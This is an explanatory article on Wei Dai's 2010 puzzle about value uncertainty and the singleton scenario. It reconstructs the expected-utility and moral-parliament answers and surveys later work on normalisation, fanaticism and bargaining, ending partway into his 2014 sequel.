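# Wei Dai's puzzle about value uncertainty and the singleton scenario

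## What did Wei Dai ask?

Wei Dai's puzzle about value uncertainty is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain. Dai, a computer engineer, posed it on 24 January 2010 in "Value Uncertainty and the Singleton Scenario", a short post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making. The puzzle concerns someone who thinks the whole future is very unlikely to come under one central power, but that such a future might bring them vastly more resources than any other. They do not know how much they would value vast resources. Dai asked whether they should put their effort into the unlikely future or into doing well in the likelier one. Dai tried two respected methods for handling this kind of uncertainty and got opposite answers.

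### Utility and diminishing returns

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the chooser's own values. Most choices can lead to several outcomes, so decision theorists average the numbers, weighting each by the probability of its outcome. That average is the choice's expected utility, and in the standard theory a rational person takes the option with the highest expected utility.

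Most goods have diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Two people with diminishing returns can still choose very differently, because returns can shrink quickly or slowly. Dai's puzzle uses one function of each kind. Under the log function, utility rises by the same amount every time the resource grows tenfold. Under the square-root function, utility rises with the square root of the resource, which also flattens out but much more slowly.

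Suppose someone must choose between a guaranteed 10,000 units of something and a gamble that yields a million units one time in five and one unit otherwise. On the log function (to base 10), the guaranteed option is worth 4 and the gamble is worth a fifth of 6, or 1.2, since the logarithm of one is zero. On the square-root function, the guaranteed option is worth 100 and the gamble about 201. So a person with the log function should take the 10,000 units, and a person with the square-root function should gamble. In Dai's puzzle, a person can't tell which function is theirs, so they can't tell whether to gamble, and the prize is the universe.

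### What a singleton is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the word "singleton" into discussions of the long-term future. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

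The definition is deliberately broad. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a ruler, in which all sufficiently advanced cultures converge on the same values, or a self-enforcing moral code spreads to everyone. A singleton can contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He also thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, a probability far above the 1% that Dai would later use.

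### The exchange of January 2009

The puzzle grew out of an argument about the wider problem of moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias from 1 January 2009, Bostrom (2009) described an approach he was working out with his Oxford colleague Toby Ord. He thought people were overconfident about their moral beliefs and asked how someone who admitted to doubt should act.

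The proposal was an imaginary parliament. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, the probability they assign to its being right. The delegates bargain over various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

Under ordinary majority rule this would break down at once. If one theory had 60 delegates and its rival 40, the 60 would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that a lottery settles each vote, so that an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of being chosen. This gives the larger group a reason to bargain for the other 40 votes, giving way on matters it cares little about to win support on those it cares about a great deal. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. Bostrom explains that the deception preserves the bargaining without real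 randomisation, which would sometimes pick an option that few delegates supported.

He gave the example of a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of happiness. The parliament would mostly serve the person's own satisfaction but would make concessions where the utilitarian delegates thought the stakes were especially high. The person might give part of their income to research on risks to human survival and otherwise live selfishly.

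Bostrom called all this an under-determined metaphor. In a comment reprinted in a later LessWrong post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he added that he wanted to rule out blackmail among the delegates but had not fully specified that rule, and that he and Ord had not settled who sets the agenda. These gaps matter for Dai's case because what a small minority can obtain depends on what it may trade and which other votes are coming.

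Robin Hanson, an economist who had helped found the blog, replied in the comments that this machinery was unnecessary. Dai recounts that Hanson suggested treating moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximising expected utility. This would mean estimating how good an action is under each moral theory, weighting each estimate by one's credence in that theory, and adding the results.

MichaelA's draft *Introduction to moral uncertainty* illustrates the method with a man called Devon, who is choosing between a fish meal and a plant meal. Devon gives 25% credence to a theory on which a fish's pleasure or suffering counts for a tenth of a human's, and 75% to a theory on which it counts for nothing. The fish meal scores −90 on the first theory and 10 on the second, while the plant meal scores 5 on both. Weighted by credence, the fish meal scores −15 and the plant meal 5. Devon should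 therefore eat the plants, even though the theory he thinks more likely favours the fish, because the fish meal scores so badly on the other theory. The calculation works because both theories use the same unit, with Devon's own enjoyment counting equally on each.

Philosophers now call this maximising expected choice-worthiness. Ord, who co-invented the parliament, later defended the method with MacAskill in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), for every case where it can be applied.

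Bostrom focused on that condition in his answer to Hanson, saying that many ethical systems do not fit standard decision theory. A Kantian theory may rank lying as worse than not lying without specifying by how much, which leaves nothing to multiply by a credence. Some theories reject the rule that one should always maximise expected utility. Bostrom's original post had also given an example in which both theories do specify amounts. An action adds 5 units to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2, perhaps by creating a new person who is happy but less happy than everyone else. Someone unsure whether to maximise the total or the average still has no obvious way to weigh the 5 against the 2.

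### Dai's narrower question

Dai's move, a year later, was to look for a case that Bostrom's answer would not cover. He fixed the moral theory. The person choosing is a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their outcomes, and accepts expected utility as the way to choose. They are unsure only which utility function is theirs. Dai called this value uncertainty and presented it as a special case of moral uncertainty in which nothing obvious stands in the way of Hanson's method. If the parliament and the expected-utility sum still disagreed there, the disagreement could not be blamed on Kantians who refuse to supply numbers. (Bostrom's total-and-average example might have given him pause, since both of those theories are consequentialist too.)

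The term has since taken on a broader meaning. *Value uncertainty* (MichaelA, 2020) applies it to any uncertainty about what a person or group values, and distinguishes four overlapping types: uncertainty about their current values, their future values, the values they would have with better knowledge, and the values they would have after some process of idealisation. MichaelA also doubts that people have a neat, stable set of values from which one could build a utility function. Dai's agent does have one but doesn't know which of two it is, which makes the problem tractable but less realistic.

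Dai also wanted to know, as a practical matter, whether people should focus mostly on a singleton scenario that they think very unlikely but potentially very good, trying either to make it more likely or to improve how it would turn out. Hanson held that the scenario already got too much attention, and Dai asked where Hanson's calculation differed from his own.

### The case in full

In Dai's scenario, there is a 1% chance that a singleton forms. If it does, the agent values their prospects as much as a 1-in-5-billion chance of controlling the entire universe. Dai explained in the comments that he meant this as a minimum, because a singleton that could not find a way to merge everyone's values could still pick one person at random and serve that person's values. If it found a better option, the agent's prospects would improve. Several readers thought this was a strange picture of how a world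 power would behave.

In the other 99% of cases no singleton forms, and the agent gets one 5-billionth of the solar system's resources. Dai measures resources in bits of negentropy, which is roughly the capacity of matter and energy to do useful work. He estimates that the solar system has 10^77 bits and the universe has 10^120, or 10^43 times as much. Nearly all resources therefore lie outside the solar system, and in this scenario other beings take them.

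For those beings, Dai pointed to *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a chapter that sketches the lives of our descendants a million years from now at the edge of a wave of colonisation. Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that no aliens stand in the way, and that technology has stopped improving and is available to nearly everyone. Useful resources are found in scattered "oases" such as stars. Colonists send a seed to an oasis, where it grows into a colony by consuming what it finds, and the colony then launches more seeds.

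Selection then favours whoever expands fastest, because they reach the next oases first. Anyone who pauses drops behind the front and has less influence there. After enough rounds, the only colonists left at the leading edge are those who expand at close to the fastest possible rate. They devote little to luxuries, strip each oasis without regard for its future, and launch so many seeds at such risk that on average only one survives to found a new colony. This is what "rapacious" and "hardscrapple" mean in the title; "hardscrapple" is an American word for a tough life without comforts. Hanson (1998) had already modelled the same race mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*.

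Hanson argued that central control could prevent this, but only if it came early enough. A strong and stable government that held all colonists to one standard personality could make colonisation as slow as colonists with that personality wanted. Once enough varied colonists are far away and moving fast, the government's threats and rewards can no longer reach them. Bostrom had cited Hanson's model as an account of what happens without a singleton before Dai's post made the same connection.

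Dai treats this future as certain if no singleton forms, but Hanson, his source, was less certain. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, and said that he was neither praising that world nor warning against it. He thought its inhabitants could still find value and happiness in their lives. Little of this affects Dai's numbers, because his agent is an ethical egoist who does not much care what others do with their resources. For simplicity, Dai set the value of everything the colonists own to zero. The frontier matters to the puzzle because it puts the rest of space out of the agent's reach.

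The agent can work on one of two projects.

| | Chance of a singleton | Agent's share of the solar system if none forms |
|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 1% | 1 in 5 billion |
| Project A | 1.001% | 1 in 5 billion |
| Project B | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |

Project A raises the chance of a singleton by one part in 100,000. Project B makes the agent a million times richer in the future that will almost certainly happen. The agent has 99% credence that their utility follows the log function and 1% that it follows the square-root function. Dai chose these figures, including the credences, to favour Project B. A remote chance at the whole universe is more attractive the faster utility grows with resources, and the square-root function, which grows faster than the log, gets only 1% credence.

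Project A is still the better choice under Hanson's method. Dai weighted the two functions by their credences, added them, and found that A would come out ahead even if its chance of success were far smaller. Under the parliament, as Dai understood it, Project B would win because the 99 delegates for the log function prefer it, and the single delegate for the square-root function has too little to offer them in exchange. Ord soon objected that the parliament would not work quite this way.

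Dai found each method attractive on its own, but he did not choose between them and asked whether there might be a better third. Both recommendations concern where one self-interested person should put their effort. The post does not compare a world under a singleton with a world of many powers. An agent who picks Project A has concluded only that a tiny improvement in a very small chance is worth more to them than a million-fold raise at home.

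## Does the expected-utility answer hold up?

On Dai's figures, Project A wins by an enormous margin. But Dai makes two claims about how secure this result is, and one of them is false. The margin also depends on how a unit of the log function compares with a unit of the square-root function, and the puzzle gives no way to settle that.

### The calculation

Stored copies of Dai's post omit its formulas, so the calculation below is reconstructed from the figures he stated. It uses base-10 logarithms and counts resources in bits.

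The agent starts with a 5-billionth of 10^77 bits, or 2 × 10^67 bits. Project B raises that to 2 × 10^73 bits, which adds 6 to the logarithm and multiplies the square root by a thousand. The whole universe, at 10^120 bits, is worth 120 on the log function and 10^60 on the square-root function. Under a singleton, the agent has a one-in-5-billion chance of getting it, so the expected utility of that chance is a 5-billionth of each value.

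| Value to the agent of | Log function | Square-root function |
|---|---|---|
| A singleton | 2.4 × 10^−8 | 2 × 10^50 |
| No singleton, starting share | 67.30 | 4.5 × 10^33 |
| No singleton, after Project B | 73.30 | 4.5 × 10^36 |

The first row needs an assumption about the draws the agent loses. A loser gets nothing, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the reconstruction leaves the loser with a single bit, whose logarithm is zero. A harsher assumption would make A look worse on the log function, but the loser's utility would have to fall below about −2 × 10^48 to change the final result.

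The next step is to weight each future by its probability, with a singleton at 1.001% under Project A and 1% under Project B.

| Expected utility | Log function | Square-root function |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 66.63 | 2.002 × 10^48 |
| Project B | 72.57 | 2.000 × 10^48 |

B leads by about 5.94 on the log function, and A leads by about 2 × 10^45 on the square-root function. Hanson's method multiplies these leads by the agent's credences in the two functions, 99% and 1%, which gives 5.88 for B and 2 × 10^43 for A. A therefore wins by about 2 × 10^43.

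Project A appeals only because of the utility function that the agent thinks is probably not theirs. On the log function, a singleton that draws lots is close to a total loss, because the agent gives up a utility of 67.30 for an expected utility near zero. Project A is therefore slightly worse than doing neither project on that function.

### Two claims about robustness

Dai correctly said that A would still have the higher expected utility if the agent had much less confidence in the square-root function. On his scale, the credence could fall from 1% to about 3 × 10^−45 before B had the higher expected utility.

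He also said that A would win if it added only 10^−30 to the probability of a singleton, instead of 0.00001. His own figures contradict this. With that increase, A gains 2 × 10^20 on the square-root function, while B gains about 4.4 × 10^36 from its million-fold raise. B is then ahead on both functions, so the two methods agree and there is no puzzle. Dai may have compared A's gain on the square-root function with only B's gain on the log function, which is about 6.

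The break-even point is about 2 × 10^−14, or about 3 × 10^−19 if a singleton would share resources equally instead of drawing lots. The mistake doesn't affect the original result, since the effect Dai assigned to Project A is about 450 million times the first figure.

### The missing common scale

One of Dai's readers raised a deeper problem. The agent has no rule for putting the two functions on one scale. A utility function represents its owner's choices among gambles, and those choices stay the same if every number in it is multiplied by the same positive constant or increased by the same amount. The log function multiplied by a trillion therefore represents the same preferences as the original. The choice of multiplier doesn't matter while the agent uses one function at a time, but it can determine the answer when they add two functions together.

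Even a change of physical unit can change which project wins. If Dai had measured negentropy in universes instead of bits, every value on the square-root function would shrink by a factor of 10^60. Every value on the log function would drop by 120, so the gaps between log values would stay the same. B's weighted lead would still be 5.88, but A's would fall to 2 × 10^−17, and B would win even though the agent faces the same projects with the same probabilities.

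Another reader asked why Dai needed such an elaborate example and proposed a simpler one. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that an action is worth 0 by your values, but think there is a 0.1% chance that it is worth 1,000,000. The alternative is certainly worth 1. The expected values are 1,000 and 1, and the reader thought it would look silly not to choose the first action. Dai replied that he wanted an example relevant to a real decision. He also found the simple answer not quite intuitive, especially with more extreme numbers. But the simple example assumes a single unit for all the values, which Dai's case lacks.

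To get such a unit, the agent needs a normalisation, a rule for putting both functions on a common scale. The reader who raised the problem mentioned measuring the fraction of the achievable utility that each option delivers. Both functions could then have a value of 1 for the whole universe, with the log function starting from 0 at one bit and the square-root function from 0 at no bits. Another rule would give one more bit the same value under both functions at the agent's starting share. A third would give the functions equal variance, a measure of spread, across the two projects. The table compares these rules with Dai's scale, and its last column gives the credence in the square-root function above which A would win.

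| Common scale | B's weighted lead on the log function | A's weighted lead on the square-root function | Winner | Credence A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's (bits, base-10 logarithms) | 5.88 | 2 × 10^43 | A | 3 × 10^−45 |
| Both from 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 2 × 10^−17 | B | 1 − 4 × 10^−14 |
| Same value for one more bit at the start | 13.5 | 9 × 10^9 | A | 1.5 × 10^−11 |
| Equal variance over the two projects | 0.99 | 0.01 | B | 0.5 |

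The 0-to-1 scale is as lopsided in its effect as Dai's scale, though it looks even-handed. An agent who was 99% sure of the *square-root* function would still have to choose B, because the log function would now dominate. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, found a similar fault in a rule from the philosopher Ted Lockhart that gives every theory the same best and worst scores. They imagine Sophie, who is almost sure of a version of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value but has a tiny credence in a theory that forbids all lying. Lockhart's rule makes one lie as bad, on the second theory, as the worst outcome on the first, 10 billion people living in agony. Sophie therefore may not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001%.

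### Can anything fix the scale?

Ord said in the comments that he would simply multiply Dai's case out, but the book he later wrote with MacAskill and Bykvist shows why multiplying can be hard. In one of its examples, the exchange rate between two theories depends on which person is used to set it. Utilitarianism counts each extra year of good life equally. Prioritarianism gives more weight to people who have had less, which the example represents by taking the square root of each person's total years. A drug would give a person nine more years. For someone aged 16, the gain is 9 on the first theory and 1 on the second, so the theories agree about this person if one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For someone aged 64, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit must equal about 17 utilitarian ones (the book rounds to 18).

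The same thing happens with Dai's functions. A wins if they are scaled to give an extra bit the same value at the agent's starting share, and B wins if they are scaled to match for someone who already owns the universe. The switch comes at a wealth of about 9 × 10^84 bits, or some 87 million solar systems, which is far more than anyone could grasp intuitively. An agent who sets the scale by something familiar will therefore get Dai's answer. This is probably the best defence of that answer, but it still needs a reason why familiar amounts of wealth should determine the value of the universe.

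Philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons mean anything. Sceptics say we can never, or almost never, compare the size of a difference on one theory with the size of a difference on another. Structuralism holds that the comparison depends only on the pattern of each theory's scores, such as their range or variance. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who use that name for the
approach, reject both views. They point out that two utilitarians might agree entirely about humans and disagree only about whether animals count. The natural comparison gives a human life the same value on both theories. But if one theory scores 100 humans at 100 and the other scores the same humans with 800 animals at 500, forcing the two maximums to match cuts the humans' value on the second theory to a fifth.

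The authors themselves treat a theory and the same theory with every value doubled as two different theories, although both recommend the same choices when taken alone. In Dai's puzzle, "1% credence in the square-root function" is therefore an incomplete description. The agent would have to say how much of that credence goes to each of the function's infinitely many multiples, and likewise for the log function.

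The authors do recommend equal variance when theories really are incomparable, because it gives each theory equal influence for a given credence. They tentatively prefer to measure variance over only the available options. With two options, this always means following whichever function has more credence, so B wins by 99 to 1. Adding the option of doing neither project doesn't change that. But this method is a fallback for when there is no fact about how the functions compare, and it can't show that Dai compared them wrongly.

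### Fanaticism

On Dai's scale, a function with 1% credence determines the choice, and one with a trillionth of that credence would do the same. Philosophers call this fanaticism: a theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false determines the choice because so much is at stake if it is true. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, under which the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. It has 1% credence in a theory of strict duties, under which they score −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot chooses the right room, even though utilitarianism favors the left.

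They also proved that this can always happen under Hanson's method. For any set of theories and options, and any credence above zero, one can add theories with no more than that credence in total whose stakes are large enough to determine the ranking.

One of Dai's readers compared the two methods to the mean and the median. Hanson's method, like a mean, gives more weight to data that are probably wrong, but a remote outlier can change its result greatly. Bostrom and Ord's method is more like a median, which outliers hardly affect. The reader leaned towards the more cautious method when people are unsure of their values, then joked about being 80% sure of this and settling the rest by an expected-utility calculation or a vote.

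Szabo and colleagues made the median into an exact rule. For each option, they line up the theories' scores and take the middle one, weighting each theory by its credence. They showed that this rule is never fanatical. In Dai's case, the middle score always comes from the log function, so B wins however one scales the two functions. But any theory with more than half the credence overrides all the others, whatever is at stake. Someone 51% sure that animals don't matter would give animal suffering no weight. Szabo and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and suggest a compromise that discards only the most extreme scores and averages the rest. If that rule discards at least 1% of the credence at each end, the square-root function drops out and B wins again.

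Doubt about values is only part of what makes Project A look fanatical. By choosing it, even an agent who was certain of the square-root function would give up a 99% chance of a million-fold raise for a chance of 2 in a million billion that the project both creates a singleton and leaves them in control of it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord make the general point that fanaticism also arises when the only uncertainty is about facts. They expect that the best solution there will probably work for moral uncertainty as well, but say that nobody has yet found a wholly satisfactory one.

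### How fast does an egoist's utility grow?

Another reader accepted the method but rejected one of its inputs. Dai had meant his numbers to favour Project B, but this reader thought their largest bias was against it, because an egoist's utility would hardly grow as fast as a square root. The reader thought the realistic candidates were a logarithm, the logarithm of a logarithm, or something even slower, perhaps with an upper limit. The reader also argued that an egoist with preferences like their own should give at least as much weight to not really being an egoist as to having the square-root function. Some alternatives to egoism, such as egalitarian principles, would strongly favour B.

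This is persuasive as psychology, since few people would stake a comfortable life on a 1-in-100 chance of owning slightly more than 10,000 times as much, as the square-root function recommends when losing means having nothing. But on Dai's scale, the agent would reject Project A only if their credence in the square-root function were below 3 × 10^−45. If the functions instead agree on the value of a small increase from the starting share, the threshold is about 1 in 65 billion, which still requires extraordinary confidence about one's own values. The reader conceded that "not at all uncertain" was an overstatement.

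### The cost of refusing long shots

An agent might decide to refuse all bets of this kind. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that this policy has drawbacks too. In their main example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade seems clearly worth making. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly die.

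Avoiding that ending requires refusing some trade along the way, or denying that if prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in the probability of winning it. They call a theory reckless if a large enough prize always justifies a bet, however small the probability of winning.

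The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility, as Dai's reader suggested an egoist might. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit, and you have to choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you 10^10 happy years on heads and one hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. The limit implies that you should take the first, giving up a 50% chance of an immensely longer life to avoid a 50% chance of one more hour of misery. A limit on moral value also has the odd consequence that the importance of helping people here can depend on how much good has already happened in distant galaxies, because that good may have brought total value close to the limit.

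Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless agent will prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. They do not say which side is right.

Their most important result for Dai's puzzle concerns uncertainty about values. Suppose an agent and every theory they take seriously rank options by expected utility, and the agent prefers any option that is better on at least one theory and no worse on the others. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight above zero. If even one theory is reckless, the agent must be too. The proof doesn't require a common scale across theories or determine what the weights should be.

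Both of Dai's functions are reckless in this sense because neither has an upper limit. The log function just requires a much larger prize. For a 1-in-5-billion chance to beat the agent's starting share on that function, the prize would have to be a number of bits with more than 336 billion zeros, whereas the universe has 10^120 bits. Once the agent has fixed the weights, a large enough prize will make the square-root function determine the choice. How large depends on the scale. On Dai's scale, one universe is more than enough. With weights that put both functions between 0 and 1 for our universe, A would win only in a universe about 6 × 10^30 times larger.

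## Does the negotiation answer hold up?

Dai argued that the moral parliament would choose Project B because the log function's 99 delegates would outvote the square-root function's one. He thought this advantage in bargaining power was so large that the details of the negotiation would hardly matter. Ord replied in the comments that he and Bostrom would not use the parliament for this problem, and that even if they did, it would not necessarily choose B.

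### Ord's objections

Ord wrote that he and Bostrom had always been tempted to treat moral uncertainty exactly like uncertainty about facts wherever they could. They reserved bargaining for hard cases where they could not, such as comparing a utilitarian theory with a Kantian one. He saw bargaining as a way to get these cases mostly right instead of having nothing to say about them, and did not think it was a plausible candidate for the one correct method. Dai's case was not hard in this sense, so they would use Hanson's method, which on Dai's figures means choosing Project A.

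Dai answered that he seemed to support bargaining more than its inventors did. He thought bargaining theory might provide the correct way to merge a person's values, even if not whole moral philosophies, and asked why Ord would simply calculate.

Ord replied that anyone who doesn't maximise expected value will usually choose badly in some example. Someone might "value-pump" them by offering a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves them worse off by their own standards. Dai suspected that delegates who could foresee this would strike a different bargain. He added that the objection, if sound, would also count against bargaining between moral theories, the only kind of bargaining Ord still had a use for.

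Whether Dai is right about the delegates depends on how much they can bargain over at once. Suppose two theories have equal credence and their delegates face two decisions. One side values winning the first at 10 and the second at 1, and the other side's values are reversed. If a coin toss settles each decision separately, each side expects a total of 5.5. If they trade, each gets 10. A parliament that takes decisions one at a time can therefore follow a plan that every delegate thinks is worse than another available plan. Newberry and Ord accept this criticism in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They say the problem disappears entirely only if the parliament settles everything in one enormous decision, which would be too complex to give much practical guidance.

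Ord also doubted that Dai's agent was uncertain about values at all. Negentropy is useful for almost anything, but it is probably not good in itself. On this view, the agent is unsure of a fact, much as someone might be unsure how much happier a million dollars would make them. If both functions are predictions of the same thing, such as years of happy life, they share the common scale that Dai's puzzle lacks, and the agent can add them.

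Dai replied that what he would do with negentropy depended largely on what he valued, which he didn't know. Ord may have been describing someone who wants happy years but doesn't know how many a universe would provide. That person can calculate, but someone who, like Dai, doesn't know whether to want happy years or something else still has no common scale for comparing them.

### Trading votes

Ord said that even if the agent did use a parliament, simple majority voting was the wrong rule. He preferred either a "random dictator" rule, under which a lottery picks the delegate who decides, or a parliament whose delegates could also bargain over future decisions, or even over all conceivable ones.

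The lottery alone changes little, since it gives Project A a 1% chance, but trading can change much more. If lotteries settle 100 decisions, the square-root delegate can expect to win one of them but cannot choose which. They could offer to give up their 1% chance in each of the other 99 in return for winning this one. The log delegates would lose a 99% chance here and gain 1% in each of 99 other decisions, so they would break even if all the decisions mattered equally to them. If Project B mattered as much to them as ten ordinary decisions, the square-root delegate would have to give up their chance in 990 other decisions.

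The square-root delegate would readily give up its say over decisions that affect only the agent's life at home. On its utility function, those decisions are worth almost nothing, because the tiny increase in the chance of a singleton is worth vastly more than a million-fold raise without one. But the log delegates have a reason to accept this trade only because, in Bostrom's version, they falsely believe that a lottery will settle the vote.

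Dai replied that he had assumed this was the agent's only decision, in which case the procedure Bostrom published does choose B with certainty. He also asked what would happen if the credence in the square-root function were only 10^−10. The delegate would then need to give up their say in about 10 billion other decisions of equal weight, and an agent who made one every second would take more than 300 years to make them all. On Dai's scale, Hanson's method would still choose A.

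So the two methods do conflict, but Dai's 1% credence is a poor example of the conflict, because a parliament with a long enough agenda might well choose Project A at that credence.

### Later versions of the bargain

Newberry and Ord developed the parliament in more detail and named its lottery rule "proportional chances voting". They kept Bostrom's deception, so the option with the most votes still wins. Delegates can trade votes between motions and propose new options.

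Their main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. A theory with 40% of her credence favours the pie, and theories with 50% between them permit the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, because even the delegates who would rather eat something else don't object to it strongly, while some object strongly to the pie or the clams. Dai's agent has no option like the curry. If the choice is all-or-nothing and is the only item on the agenda, Newberry and Ord's parliament chooses B, as Dai said.

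A compromise is possible if the agent can divide their effort between the projects. Suppose each project's effect is proportional to the effort put into it. Putting half the effort into Project B would make the agent 500,000 times richer if no singleton forms, a gain of 5.7 on the log function instead of 6. The log delegates would not concede that much, because a lottery would give them a 99% chance of the full 6, worth 5.94. But they would prefer any split that gives Project A less than about 13% of the effort to the lottery, and the square-root delegate would prefer any split that gives A more than 1%. Dai chose a log function to favour Project B, but that function also makes his 99 log delegates very willing to compromise.

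The agent needs a theory of bargaining to find one point in that range. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) replaced the voting with John Nash's bargaining solution. For each possible deal, the agent works out how much each side gains compared with what that side would get if talks failed. The agent then raises each gain to the power of its credence in that side's theory, multiplies the results, and picks the deal with the largest product. Multiplying one side's utilities by a trillion doesn't change which deal wins, so the agent doesn't need to put the sides' utilities on a common scale.

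The agent needs to know what happens if the talks fail, but the talks are imaginary, so it has to choose a fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention several, including a lottery between the theories and doing nothing, but don't settle on one. In Dai's case, the square-root function gets about 1% of the effort if the fallback is the lottery and about 12% if it is doing nothing. The agent avoids the arbitrary choice of scale but has to make another arbitrary choice here. This one matters far less, since the choice of scale could change the whole decision.

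In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Harry Lloyd objects that Nash's solution penalises theories for being averse to risk. He imagines a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If the first theory is risk-averse in a particular way and the second is not, global health gets only half the money. Lloyd would instead let each theory own a share of the donor's resources equal to the donor's credence in it, and let the theories trade. Where the donor cannot divide the options, each theory owns a chance of winning a lottery.

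The table applies these methods to Dai's case, assuming that the agent has no other decisions to trade.

| Method | If the agent must pick one project | If the agent can divide their effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's, on Dai's scale | A | All on A |
| Newberry and Ord's vote | B | Between 1% and 13% on A |
| Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, lottery if talks fail | 1% chance of A | About 1% on A |
| Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, nothing done if talks fail | 1% chance of A | About 12% on A |
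| Lloyd's property rights | 1% chance of A | 1% on A |

None of the bargaining methods gives Project A more than about an eighth of the effort, and none ignores it completely once effort is divisible. Many people find that kind of result attractive. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, splitting their money between causes in proportion to their credence in the theories behind them. Plant had defended a similar "internal bargaining" approach in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), but he expected that when resources were indivisible, the rest of the agent would overpower a theory with very low credence and very high stakes.

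Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were less convinced. In 2019 they tentatively preferred maximising expected choice-worthiness, and in the version they published in 2023 they left open whether bargaining was better than that method with a suitable normalisation. Newberry and Ord point to another problem. When an agent gives three theories equal credence, a parliament can prefer option 1 to option 2, option 2 to option 3, and option 3 to option 1. Dai's two functions cannot produce such a cycle, but an agent who took a third one seriously might face it.

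### Paying to find out

One of Dai's readers thought it a worse defect that the negotiation approach gives the agent no reason to find out what their values are. Suppose an oracle could tell Dai's agent which function is theirs. It has a 99% chance of naming the log function and a 1% chance of naming the square-root function, and whichever it names gets all 100 seats. On average, the log delegates can expect 99 seats after the answer and the square-root delegate can expect one, which is what they have now. The same is true of any evidence, because a rational person cannot expect in advance that evidence will move their credence in a particular direction. If a lottery settles votes, neither side would give up anything to get the answer.

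Yet it would plainly be useful for the agent to learn which function is theirs. Under Hanson's method, they could then take Project B if it was the log function and Project A otherwise.

The same reader suggested a repair in which each delegate predicts the results of an inquiry as if their own values were correct. The log delegates would then be sure of going from 99 seats to 100, and the square-root delegate from one to 100, so both would pay for the inquiry. The delegates commit to their predictions beforehand and cannot reinterpret the result afterwards, so the repair doesn't decide the conclusion in advance, as another reader worried it would.

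A commenter on Plant's post later made the same proposal, and Lloyd builds it into his account by making each theory's agent certain that its theory is true. Plant wondered what an oracle could achieve if every sub-agent was certain and would never change its mind. The commenter replied that the oracle's answer changes the person's credences, which determine how much each sub-agent owns, so no sub-agent has to be persuaded.

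The repair makes the delegates value information, but it also gives them a reason to gamble. Suppose a study has a 60% chance of a positive result if the log function is right and a 40% chance if the square-root function is. A positive result should lower the agent's credence in the square-root function from 1% to about 0.7%, and a negative one should raise it to about 1.5%. But each side's delegates think they have a 60% chance of winning an even bet on the result. If each side stakes one seat, the square-root function ends up with either none or two, so weak evidence eliminates a theory or doubles its power. To prevent this, the agent would have to ban such bets while still allowing the trades that made bargaining attractive.

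### Tom and Eve

Dai himself found a more serious problem with trading. In October 2014 he posted on LessWrong what is in substance a sequel to the 2010 problem, asking how a person should weigh values that place enormous importance on vast resources against values that don't.

The sequel begins with two people who don't know how large the universe is. They think it is equally likely to support only about 10^120 computing operations or at least 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares much more about the near future. They bet that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large.

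Eve expects to gain $450,000 on average. Tom expects to lose the same amount, but he is happy to bet because extra money spent on improving the future does incomparably more good in the large universe. Both are better off by their own standards.

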